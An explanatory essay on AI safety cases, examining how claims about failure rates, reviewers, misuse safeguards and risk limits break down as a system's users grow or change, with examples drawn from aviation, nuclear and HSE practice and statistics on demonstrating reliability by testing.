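# Do safety cases for AI systems survive changes in who uses them and how many do?

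## What is a safety case, and what does it say about its users?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated operational context. The system may be a nuclear plant, a railway, an aircraft or, more recently, an AI model. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe the usual sequence. A developer writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to put the system into service. An independent party reviews it, and a board or a regulator then uses it to decide. They use "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose models, which companies tend to release to very large numbers of people for open-ended use.

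The last words of the definition cover the users. For a general-purpose AI model, Buhl and colleagues include who can access it, and in what ways, among the key elements of the operational context. A safety case is therefore an argument that a system is safe enough for certain people using it in certain ways, and it gives no assurance about anyone else.

### Where safety cases came from

The British nuclear industry adopted the first formal safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper by safety researchers at the University of York (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Until then, assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly meant making sure that equipment met design rules. A run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that a company could obey every rule without assessing the safety of its system as a whole. Safety cases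 made the company responsible for that assessment. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them that it is safe.

Regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical installations and railways now have to approve a safety case before they license an operator. The UK Ministry of Defence requires one for all equipment it acquires. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had safety cases drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of diagramming claims and the evidence that supports them. AI developers took up the method much later. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both written safety cases into their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024.

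Safety cases are widely used, but it is less certain how well they work. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way, partly because rare accidents are hard to study. Critics within safety engineering argue that good safety cases are difficult to write and review, so a bad one can leave everybody falsely reassured.

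### Claims, arguments and evidence

An invented example shows how the parts fit together. A pharmacy chain wants to give its 2,000 pharmacists a chatbot that answers questions about doses. The top claim of its safety case is that, on average, no more than one dangerous answer in ten years will get past a pharmacist to a patient. Three smaller claims support it:

- At most one answer in 100,000 is dangerous. The evidence is a test on 300,000 questions from the chain's own records, which produced no dangerous answers. That result supports the figure at 95% confidence.
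- Pharmacists catch 99 of every 100 dangerous answers. The evidence is a trial in which researchers planted errors.
- Pharmacists ask a million questions a year. The evidence is the log of a pilot project.

The argument is the reasoning that connects these claims to the top one. If the system answers a million questions a year and at most one answer in 100,000 is dangerous, it gives at most ten dangerous answers a year. If pharmacists catch 99% of those, at most one gets through every ten years on average. Without that reasoning, the chain would have test results but no explanation of why they are enough. Feakins and colleagues find this fault in one published safety argument about AI and cyberattacks, where a claim rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two.

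Safety engineers use the term *demand* for one occasion on which someone asks the system to act. A demand is one question to the pharmacy chatbot or one message to ChatGPT.

The *failure rate per demand* is the probability that a randomly drawn demand leads to a failure, here at most one in 100,000. The rate depends on which stream of demands is drawn from, so the same software can have different failure rates with pharmacists and with their customers.

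*Exposure* is the number of demands over a stated period, here a million a year. Multiplying exposure by the failure rate per demand gives the expected number of failures in that period.

The *operational profile* is the share of real demands that falls into each class. OpenAI publishes something close to one for ChatGPT. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026, practical guidance made up 28.1% of consumer requests, writing 21.4%, and programming, maths and data analysis 4.6%. The *test profile* is the share of test questions in each class. Where the two profiles differ, the failure rate measured in the test may not match the rate in use.

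A *defeater* is a reason to doubt one of the case's claims, pieces of evidence or inferences. Buhl and colleagues point out that evidence usually gives a reason to believe a safety claim without proving it, and a defeater can override that reason. In the pharmacy, finding that pharmacists on night shifts pass answers on without reading them would be a defeater.

Now suppose the chain puts the same chatbot into a free app for its customers, who ask 50 million questions a year. The safety case would no longer hold, even though the software had not changed. Even if the failure rate stayed the same, the chatbot would give up to 500 dangerous answers a year, and no pharmacist would see them before the patients did. There is also little reason to expect the same rate, because customers describe their medicines differently from pharmacists and ask about other things, so the 300,000 test questions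 would no longer resemble the real ones.

### What belongs in the scope

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components and sketch what a developer might write under each for a current frontier model. They offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim such a case would be sufficient.

| Component | What it contains | Entry in the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system, its deployment context and the conditions under which the argument holds | Anyone with a free online account can use the model; an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff |
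| Objectives | What "safe enough" means | A probability below 10⁻⁷ a year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths |
| Arguments | Claims that together imply that the system meets the objectives | The model is not capable enough to cause serious harm, even if it attempts to |
| Evidence | The results behind the claims, and how the developer obtained them | Capability tests, reports from outside testers, expert consultation, forecasts of later improvements |

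Buhl and colleagues' requirements for a safety case's scope bear most directly on users. The developer should specify the system, its intended deployment, and any other restrictions, such as an expiry date, uses the case does not cover, or an assumption that a given safeguard will resist attempts to get around it. The developer should also go through possible changes to the system or its deployment context, and state which the case already covers and which would require an updated case. Their example of a change in deployment context is "expanding access".

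This rule is demanding but leaves the developer a lot of room. A developer could comply by writing that any expansion of access calls for a new case, or that none does, provided that reviewers accept the reasoning. The rule also refers to access, meaning who may use the system, and the number of people who actually use it can grow enormously while the terms of access stay the same.

The sketch itself has this gap. Its margin of safety covers a year of expected gains from better prompting and better surrounding software, plus a stated amount of further training, and the developer must prepare a new case once the model has passed those limits. The sketch sets no limit on the number of users, the number of messages or the mix of people sending them. That may be defensible for this argument, because the size of a model's audience matters much less if the model really cannot help to cause a disaster.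 It is harder to defend for an argument that relies on safeguards or on how people behave, as the pharmacy's does.

The amount of use matters more under the sample objective, which caps the chance of disaster for the whole system at one in ten million per year, however much people use it. If each demand carries a small, independent chance of disaster, doubling the number of demands per year halves the failure rate per demand that the objective allows.

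Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that broad scopes are particularly difficult for frontier AI, because nobody can assess every risk scenario for a system that people may use for anything. They suggest that developers may have to write narrower cases, for specific applications rather than general release. They also expect pressure to broaden cases, because both developers and society benefit when a case covers more uses.

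### How fast the users can change

A description of access to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, as open to "anyone with a free online account" would stay the same even if the number of users grew from a hundred million to a billion.

*OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave figures of 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. CTV News reported that the count had reached 900 million by late February 2026 and that the company announced more than a billion active users later that year. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave a total of 1.2 billion weekly users. That company-wide total may include people who don't use ChatGPT, but OpenAI's Adam Fry has since given the same figure for ChatGPT alone. He said it had grown from one billion in two months, according to *ChatGPT Is At 20%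 Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026).

Exposure is harder to estimate, because the latest published count of daily messages is from mid-2025. It comes from a study by researchers at Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, summarised in the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. About 700 million weekly users were then sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, or between three and four each. At the same rate, 1.2 billion users would send a little over four billion a day. This extrapolation may well be too low, because OpenAI has found that people use ChatGPT more often the longer they have it.

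The user base also changed as it grew. OpenAI describes it as increasingly global and diverse in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The requests changed too. Rijo reports that writing fell from 34.1% of them in July 2024 to 21.4% in September 2026. So the exposure and the operational profile changed together.

Changes in a product's users matter less if the company writes a new safety case, with current user figures, for every model. OpenAI has replaced the models behind ChatGPT many times since 2023, and each new model needs a fresh assessment anyway. But a product that gains 200 million users in two months can outgrow its safety case before the next model arrives, and a new case only helps if it reexamines the users as well as the model.

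### A document for the whole life of the system

Safety engineers have long held that work on a safety case should continue after the decision to release a system. Feakins and colleagues describe a safety case as a document that developers start when development begins and maintain until they retire the system. They complain that most work on AI safety cases focuses on deployment and argues, in effect, that the developer tested the finished model and found nothing wrong. They argue that no other safety-critical industry would accept this. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are one step among many. A safety case written once, to justify a decision, risks becoming "paper safety", the field's term for a bureaucratic exercise in which anything gets approved.

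Most of their examples concern early decisions about a system, such as the choice of training data or model architecture. They give much less guidance on what should happen when the users change. Still, the principle applies at least as strongly after release. If the pharmacy chain files its safety case away on launch day, nobody has the job of noticing that customers have started using the system.

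The two groups disagree less on this point than the tone of the criticism suggests. Buhl and colleagues also call for a living document, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl's paper discusses the matter, if briefly. Buhl and colleagues want the developer of a deployed system to track measurements that bear on the claims in its safety case. For instance, if the case assumes that the model refuses a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should check that share in real use. They also want the developer to identify in advance the conditions that would require an update. Their two examples are a new jailbreak (a technique for getting a model to ignore its safety training) and a significant enhancement of the system after release. A developer who watched for only those two could go from a hundred million users to a billion without revisiting the case.

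## Which claims depend on who uses the system and how many people do?

Some claims in a safety case stay true no matter who uses the system or how many people do. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues describes a trillion-parameter model trained with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and neither number changes when another million people sign up. But a reviewer learns little about safety from such facts. The safety argument depends on claims about what happens when people use the model, and some of these are far more sensitive to a change in users than others.

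Buhl and colleagues list four ways to argue directly that a model's risk is low: the model lacks the capability to cause serious harm, control measures prevent it from doing so, it reliably avoids causing harm that it could cause, or other AI systems have verified that it won't cause any. Each argument needs several smaller claims. An argument from control measures might need one claim about how often a monitor detects trouble and another about how quickly staff react. Growth in use breaks these smaller claims one at a time, so this section sorts them individually.

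| Claim | Does it depend on who the users are? | Does it depend on how much they use it? | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one answer in 100,000 is dangerous | Yes | No, if the mix of questions stays the same | New users ask harder or vaguer questions |
| At most five people a year will die; this will never happen | Yes | Yes | Exposure grows faster than the failure rate falls |
| The tests resemble real use | Yes | A little | Real questions drift away from the test questions, and rare kinds start to turn up |
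| Few users mean harm, and the safeguards stop them | Yes | Mainly through the number of people | More attackers try, and one who succeeds can tell the others |
| Staff review every flagged conversation the same day | Yes | Yes | Flags arrive faster than staff can read them |
| Failures are independent | A little | No, but the damage from a shared fault does | One fault reaches everyone at once |
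| The model cannot do this | A little | A little | Users find better ways to draw the capability out, or supply what the model lacks |
| Each use does the same small amount of harm | Yes | Yes | Many people act on the same advice |

### Rates, totals and tests

A health app's failure rate per question stays the same if it gains a million users who ask the same mix of questions as existing users. The rate changes if the new users ask more about drug interactions and less about opening hours, even when the total number of questions stays the same.

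A claim about total harm depends on both the mix of questions and their number. So does the claim "this will never happen", even though it contains no number, because taken literally it covers every question the system will ever receive. It therefore becomes a stronger claim each time the user base grows, while the evidence for it does not grow.

The claim that tests resemble real use depends mostly on who uses the system, but growth alone can also weaken it. If one demand in ten million is of a kind the developer never thought to test, a product with a million demands a year would receive one about once a decade. At four billion demands a day, roughly ChatGPT's volume, it would receive 400 of them daily.

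### Attackers and the people watching for them

Claims about misuse depend more on the number of people using the system than on the number of messages they send. If the same home cooks ask for ten times as many recipes, the number of attackers doesn't change. Who has access also matters a great deal, since a hundred thousand anonymous accounts are far more likely to include someone who means harm than a hundred vetted laboratories are. An average failure rate is a poor guide to misuse because attackers choose their requests. If one phrasing in a million gets past a safeguard, ordinary users will hardly ever enter it, but an attacker who finds it will use it every time.

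Claims that depend on human reviewers fail abruptly when flags arrive faster than the reviewers can read them. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. Suppose a product has two million conversations a day and the assistant flags one in 10,000. Four reviewers who can each read 60 flags a day can handle the resulting 200. If use doubles, 400 flags arrive each day and the reviewers can read only 240. After a month they have 4,800 unread flags, and a new one waits about 20 days. The developer can hire more reviewers or set the assistant to flag less, but flagging less weakens a different claim in the same safety case. A change in who uses the product can have the same effect without any growth. If a few thousand of the users were crime novelists, their conversations could trigger more flags than the four reviewers can read.

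The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States, advises manufacturers on when they may count on a pilot to handle a failure. According to its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), they may do so if the crew can deal with the failure without neglecting other safety tasks and without exceptional skill or strength, and they should consider how long a pilot takes to respond. An AI developer could similarly state what its safety claim assumes about its reviewers, including the number of flags per person at which the claim stops being true.

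Even if a developer responds to faults quickly, the number of people affected depends on how heavily the system is used. Suppose a developer promises to withdraw any faulty update within six hours, and always does. In that time, a faulty update can affect up to 500,000 conversations if the system handles two million a day, and up to five million if it handles 20 million. With that growth, the claim that only a limited number of people would ever see a bad update becomes false, even though the developer has kept the promise that supported it.

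### Failures that arrive together

Safety cases often multiply small probabilities to get very small ones, which is valid only if the failures are independent. The pharmacy chain did this when it assumed that pharmacists would miss only 1% of the chatbot's ten dangerous answers a year. But pharmacists achieved that rate on errors that researchers had planted. If the chatbot's real mistakes are plausible enough that pharmacists miss half of them, five a year reach patients, 50 times the number in the safety case.

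The FAA warns that engineers often judge a failure probability acceptable because they assume that systems fail independently, which may not be true in practice. It therefore recommends separate studies of anything that could disable several systems at once, such as a fire, a burst tyre, or an error in the design or maintenance of all of them. Engineers call multiple failures with a single cause a common-cause failure.

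A popular AI model is prone to common-cause failures because every user depends on the same software. The number of users barely affects whether failures share a cause, which depends on the system's design, but it does determine how bad a shared failure can be. Suppose a dosing chatbot has a one in a hundred chance each year of a faulty update that misleads one user in a thousand before anyone withdraws it. Such an update would mislead ten people if the chatbot had 10,000 users, and 10,000 people within the same few hours if it had ten million. Assuming that failures are independent is equally wrong in both cases, but the error hardly matters for the smaller product.

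### What the model cannot do

Inability claims depend least on who uses the system and how many people do, since a model that really can't design a working pathogen can't do so for any user. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases for frontier AI to rely on such claims.

However, the developer knows only that its testers failed to get the model to do something. A few dozen testers will try fewer approaches in a few weeks than a million users will in a year. The sketch's one-year margin for better prompting has a related weakness, because people find improvements by trying things, and a billion users may find more in a year than a thousand would. Extra users probably matter less and less, since good techniques spread online whoever finds them. Going from a test team to a million members of the public should therefore matter more than going from a million to a billion.

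These claims also depend on who the users are. Many dangerous tasks have several steps, and a model that cannot complete them all may still supply the one that a particular person is missing. The claim that a model cannot get a novice through such a task may therefore be true even if the model can get a trained chemist through it. Testing with novices is not enough to support a claim about trained chemists.

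### Harm that grows faster than use

For some harms, the risk per use rises as more people use the system, unlike in the cases so far, where it stayed the same. A navigation app saves one driver five minutes by sending them down a quiet side street, but it causes a traffic jam if it sends 5,000 drivers there on the same morning. If an assistant advises one saver to sell a small company's shares, the price doesn't change, but if 100,000 savers get the same advice in one morning, most of them sell at a loss.

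In the simplest case, the harm per use is proportional to the number of users, *n*, so it equals *kn* for some constant *k*. If each person uses the system once, the total harm is *n* × *kn* = *kn*², so ten times as many users cause a hundred times as much harm. Testing individual answers would not reveal this, because each answer is reasonable on its own. The developer would have to simulate many people acting on the answers at once, or watch for the effect as use grows.

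Buhl and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that safety cases may need arguments about the diffuse effects of widespread use, but they set this aside because developers' own safety policies concentrate on dangerous capabilities. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) proposes whole-system safety cases that also cover the broader social impact of AI. Growth can also lower the failure rate. More users report more faults, and a developer who fixes them promptly will have a safer product than one with few customers and no complaints.

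### A limit per use, per person or in total?

Even if the failure rate stays constant, growth in use can break a safety case, depending on how its objectives state the limit on risk. A limit per use caps the risk in each conversation, flight or mile. A limit per person caps the risk to one individual in a year. A total limit caps the harm from all use combined. While the amount of use is constant, each limit can be converted into the others by multiplication. When use grows, a system can stay within its limit per use and still exceed its total limit.

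Aviation limits the risk of a catastrophic failure across all use of an airplane type, but engineers mostly apply this as a limit per use. US regulations require any catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". The FAA takes this to mean that the condition is not expected to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes of a given type. For calculations, it uses a probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight hour.

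The number is about sixty years old. As the FAA tells it, British regulators worked it out while certifying Concorde in the 1960s:

1. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours.
2. They estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused 10% of these, which gives one per ten million hours.
3. They assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 system failures that could destroy it, and shared the allowance equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each.

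That calculation doesn't use the size of the fleet, but Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes an alternative derivation that does. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, an allowance of 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition adds up to about one catastrophe over the life of the fleet, which is already a generous reading of "not anticipated".

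Rushby then points out that recent aircraft types include thousands of airplanes, which fly more hours a year for more years, but the limit is still 10⁻⁹ per hour. Even if each airplane flew only as many hours as before, a fleet of 5,000 would log about 500 million hours. If all 100 failure conditions occurred at exactly the hourly limit, 50 of those aircraft would be lost to system failures, far more than the limit on total losses allows.

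Airlines don't lose aircraft at anything like that rate, and the FAA has kept the number because safety in service remains acceptable. It credits this to combining numbers with other requirements. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. The FAA also says that the figures are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The manufacturer must still show that the failure is not expected during the entire life of all the aircraft under the certificate. An AI developer that borrowed only the 10⁻⁹ figure would be copying the part of the rule that takes no account of growth.

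### Individual risk and societal risk

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets separate limits for individuals and for large accidents. It puts the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who bear a risk in the wider interest of society. A risk of 1 in a million a year counts as broadly acceptable. Burnup and Smith, two risk consultants, report that industry widely uses the document to set its own limits, and HSE said in 2025 that it has no intention of changing the principles.

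A limit on risk per person doesn't tighten as more people are exposed. In the late 1990s, the average risk of death from domestic gas and similar uses in Great Britain was about one in 1.5 million a year, below the threshold for broadly acceptable risk. Across some 57 million people, that still meant nearly 40 deaths a year. HSE took enforcement action anyway, because many of the cases involved landlords who had skipped cheap safety checks. It accepts that a low average risk can add up to a total that society would not tolerate.

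Per-person risk limits are also easy to game. An employer can cut each worker's risk by regularly replacing workers, without preventing any deaths. HSE deals with this by assessing a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure, usually someone near the worst end. Near a nuclear plant, one such person is a child who never leaves the nearest house. HSE also expects someone to check whether the real people at risk still fit the hypothetical profile, and to consider stricter measures if they don't. An AI developer could make nearly the same check by describing the heaviest or most vulnerable user its safety case covers, then looking for real users beyond that description.

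For large accidents, regulators use an FN-curve, which plots the estimated frequency of events that kill at least *N* people against *N*. HSE's main criterion is one point on such a curve. The risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year for a single industrial activity. The figure comes from the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE cautions that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites.

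For comparison, the sample objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch requires that an event killing 1,000 people happen less than once in ten million years. One common way to extend HSE's point is to lower the permitted frequency by the same factor as the deaths rise. That would allow an event killing 1,000 people once in 100,000 years, so the AI objective is about a hundred times stricter.

An FN-curve counts deaths in a single event, so it fits some AI harms poorly. A chatbot that contributed to 300 deaths a year, one at a time, would never show up on it. The criterion also applies to one site at a time. Fifty sites that each just met it would together have about a 1% chance per year of such an accident. Weinberg (1981) addressed the same problem for nuclear power in *The future of nuclear energy*. He counted about 500 large reactors in operation or soon to start, and argued that a major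 commitment to nuclear power would need a lower probability of a serious accident at each plant. If each reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a serious accident per year, 500 reactors would have one every 40 years on average, and 5,000 would have one every four years.

### The same chatbot after tenfold growth

A hypothetical chatbot advises people on their symptoms. It has four million users who each consult it ten times a year, and it causes one death per 20 million consultations. Its safety case sets three limits: one death per ten million consultations, a one-in-a-million risk of death per user per year, and five deaths a year in total. Use then grows tenfold, either because more people join or because the same people consult it more often. The software and the death rate per consultation don't change.

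| | Before | Ten times as many users | Same users, ten times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations a year | 40 million | 400 million | 400 million |
| Deaths per consultation | 1 in 20 million: pass | 1 in 20 million: pass | 1 in 20 million: pass |
| Risk per user per year | 1 in 2 million: pass | 1 in 2 million: pass | 1 in 200,000: **fail** |
| Expected deaths a year | 2: pass | 20: **fail** | 20: **fail** |

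A developer that used only the per-consultation limit would report that nothing had changed. If it used only the per-person limit, it would detect the growth in just one of the two cases.

### Should growth count against a system?

Those who favour a rate would say the 20 deaths prove very little, because the chatbot is also helping ten times as many people. HSE makes this point about electricity, which kills people every year in Britain but saves many more through heating, lighting and life-support machines. A related approach compares the system with whatever people would use instead. Buhl and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which safety cases commonly require to be at least as safe as a human driver. If the cars crash half as often per mile, a cap on their total crashes would at some point force people to drive themselves, and more of them would die.

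The same reasoning can also favor the chatbot. Suppose the alternative is a telephone line whose nurses cause one death per five million calls. If all 400 million consultations replace calls, the chatbot causes 20 deaths and the nurses would have caused 80. A cap of five deaths a year would limit the chatbot to 100 million consultations. The nurses would handle the other 300 million and cause 60 deaths, so the cap would raise total deaths from 20 to 65.

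That result depends on the word "all", and it can become false as use grows. The first 40 million consultations may well come from people who would otherwise have phoned a nurse, but many of the next 360 million may come from people with a mild cold who would have gone to bed. If those people gain nothing from the advice, the chatbot prevents six deaths in the first group and causes 18 in the second, a net increase of 12. So even a comparison with the alternative needs a deployment assumption about who the users are, and a developer can't carry that assumption over from the first million users to the next hundred million without checking it.

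The argument for a cap is much stronger when nothing can offset the harm. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, a rate of one pandemic per trillion helpful conversations doesn't make the harm acceptable. Most of the victims would never have used the model, and no amount of help with other people's ordinary tasks would compensate them. The harm would also arrive in one event, so developers might have no chance to learn from the first failure and reduce the rate afterwards. A safety case for this kind of disaster therefore has to consider the probability that it ever happens, which rises with every additional use that carries some risk.

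A rate or a comparison works reasonably well for harms that are separate, limited in size and borne mostly by the people who benefit, such as bad advice on a rash. A cap is better for large single events that harm outsiders. Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to acquire separate objectives for specific risks as the methods improve, as those in nuclear energy have, which would let one safety case use both kinds of limit.

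Anyone who sets a cap then has to decide what it covers. The FAA wants no catastrophic failure on any transport airplane, but it certifies one type at a time, so in practice each manufacturer answers for its own type. If an AI developer capped the risk over the life of each model, it would get a new risk allowance with every release, and some developers release several models a year. An annual cap on the company's whole product would prevent this, but ten companies with a tenth of the users each could still pass a test that one company with all the users would fail.

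## How do rare failures add up at scale?

If a chatbot fails once in a million messages, someone who sends it 20 messages a day will wait 137 years on average to see a failure. Ten million such people will see 200 failures a day between them.

If a system's failure rate per demand is *p*, the expected number of failures in *n* demands is *np*. This is true whether or not the failures are independent, because expected values can always be added.

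The chance of at least one failure depends on independence. A single demand succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. If the demands are independent, all *n* succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of one in a million, the two formulas give:

| Demands | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
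| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

For a small product, the expected number of failures is nearly the same as the probability of at least one, and the developer can reasonably ask whether a failure will ever happen. Once the expected number passes about three, at least one failure is almost certain, and it is more useful to ask how many there will be.

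### What clean tests can show

A developer has to infer *p* from tests. Safety-critical software must usually complete a long run of tests without any failure.

Suppose the software passes *N* tests in a row. If its real failure rate were *q*, the chance of this would be (1 − *q*)ᴺ, which shrinks as *q* grows. The developer picks a small probability α, usually 5% or 1%, and solves (1 − *q*)ᴺ = α for *q*. Software with a failure rate above *q* would have had a chance of less than α of passing all the tests, so the developer can claim a rate of at most *q* with confidence 1 − α.

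Taking logarithms gives *N* = ln α / ln(1 − *q*), which is very close to −ln α / *q* when *q* is small. For α = 5%, −ln α is about 3, so *q* is about 3/*N*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, 3,000 clean tests support a failure rate below one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so the same claim needs about 4,600 clean tests. The pharmacy chain used the rule of three to get a rate of one in 100,000 from 300,000 clean answers.

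Engineers ran a test of this kind for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where software shuts down the reactor in an emergency. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recount in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* that the software was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant's safety case then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware backup could support a stronger claim. Regulators licensed the reactor before the statistical test was run, accepting the software on other evidence, such as the quality of its production process.

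*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) evidently describes the same test, though it doesn't name the reactor. A demand was a set of sensor readings that called for a shutdown. The utility had a simulator that could produce demands in realistic proportions, and the software had to handle 5,000 of them without a failure. Handling 4,603 without a failure would have been enough for 99% confidence in the one-in-1,000 claim.

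Littlewood and Wright also considered what to do if the software fails partway through the test. Fixing the fault and repeating the same test is not enough, because any software will eventually pass if it is retested often enough, even if nobody fixes anything. They propose counting every demand so far, including the failure, and not assuming that the repair made the software more reliable. By their calculation, a failure on the 1,000th demand raises the next target from 4,602 failure-free demands to 5,635. An AI developer who patches a model after each failed safety test, then reports only the final successful run, makes the mistake they warn about.

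### A billion queries a day

The Sizewell test was feasible because a reactor rarely needs an emergency shutdown. The 5,000 simulated demands probably far exceeded the number of real demands the plant would ever produce. A popular chatbot, however, receives far more requests in use than in testing.

If an AI system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most one in 1,000. At a billion queries a day, that could still mean up to a million failures a day. The true number may be far lower, but showing that would take more tests.

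To claim at most one expected failure in *n* uses, a developer has to show that the failure rate is below 1/*n*. By the rule of three, this takes about 3*n* tests without a failure. For a system that handles a billion queries a day, that means about three billion tests to support the claim for one day and more than a trillion to support it for a year. The tests must also represent real use, which becomes harder to ensure when the users change.

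When the expected number of failures is one, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a way to estimate the chance of no failures at all. If an observer starts with no knowledge of a system and watches it run for some time without failing, it has an even chance of running for the same time again without failing. When use is counted in separate demands instead of time, the chance that the next *n* demands are free of failures after *N* failure-free tests is about *N*/(*N* + *n*).

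After 4,602 clean tests, the chance of handling the next 46 demands without a failure is 99%, but for the next 1,000 it is 82%. The pharmacy chain's 300,000 clean tests give a 50% chance of no failures in the next 300,000 questions. At four billion messages a day, 300,000 arrive in six and a half seconds. A developer with no other evidence would need 19*n* clean tests to be 95% sure of *n* clean uses.

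Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once every 5,000 years of running time. No test team would find such a fault by waiting for it to cause an error. With a million copies running all the time, each of these faults would cause about 200 errors a year.

### Why testing alone is not enough

The argument that testing cannot establish very low failure rates dates from the early 1990s, when aircraft makers were giving software control of flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to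 114 years, and a single failure would still be too little data for a good estimate.

Butler and Finelli also show how much the testing time depends on how often the system acts. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that acts ten times a second needs those 1.14 million years of testing, while one that acts once a month needs 16 days. They doubted that having the system act less often would help with flight control, which can't be slowed down. But the dependence explains why a test that is practical for a rarely used system can be impractical for a heavily used one with the same safety target.

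Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on, because the faults that cause the most failures turn up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They concluded that even if engineers built highly reliable software, they wouldn't know it was that reliable until it had been in use for a very long time.

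AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run huge numbers of queries in parallel. Three billion test queries would be expensive, but a company that answers more than that every day could run them. Somebody would then have to judge all the answers. A developer whose grader misses half of the failures needs twice as many tests, and no number of tests will reveal a kind of failure that the grader never recognises.

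About 20 years after their original argument, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar view in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the judging of results mattered more. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can afford.

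### Adding other evidence

The main reply to this argument is that developers know more about a system than its test results. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor can use that knowledge to state how probable each possible failure rate is (the prior), then update those probabilities with the test results.

Few assessors could honestly give a probability for every possible failure rate, so they often choose a mathematically convenient distribution instead. Its shape adds assumptions that nobody has justified, and these can determine the result when the tests show no failures.

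In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced, the assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is below this figure". Many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that is worst for the safety claim.

The idea grew out of reasoning at Sizewell. As Bishop and colleagues describe it, people there were reasonably confident that the software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so they thought it was cautious enough to treat one in 1,000 as the true rate. But for someone who is 99% sure of the first figure, there is still a 1% chance that the rate is higher. If the software would fail every time in that 1% of cases, which is the worst possibility, the overall chance of failure on the next demand is about one in 100, ten times worse than the supposedly cautious figure.

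Tests can rule out such extreme cases quickly, and after that a strong prior greatly reduces the testing needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars, using a human record in the United States of 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its cars were at least as safe. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million miles, while one who was 10% confident would need 476 million.

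The difference comes from the starting odds. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1, so the clean miles only have to slightly more than double the odds. Starting from 10% confidence, they have to multiply the odds by 171.

However many miles the car drives without failure, they cannot support a claim stronger than the assessor's starting target, which here is a hundred times safer than human drivers. The assessor also needs a good reason for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, could provide that reason because engineers can verify them by conventional methods. A general-purpose language model has no obvious equivalent of these backups.

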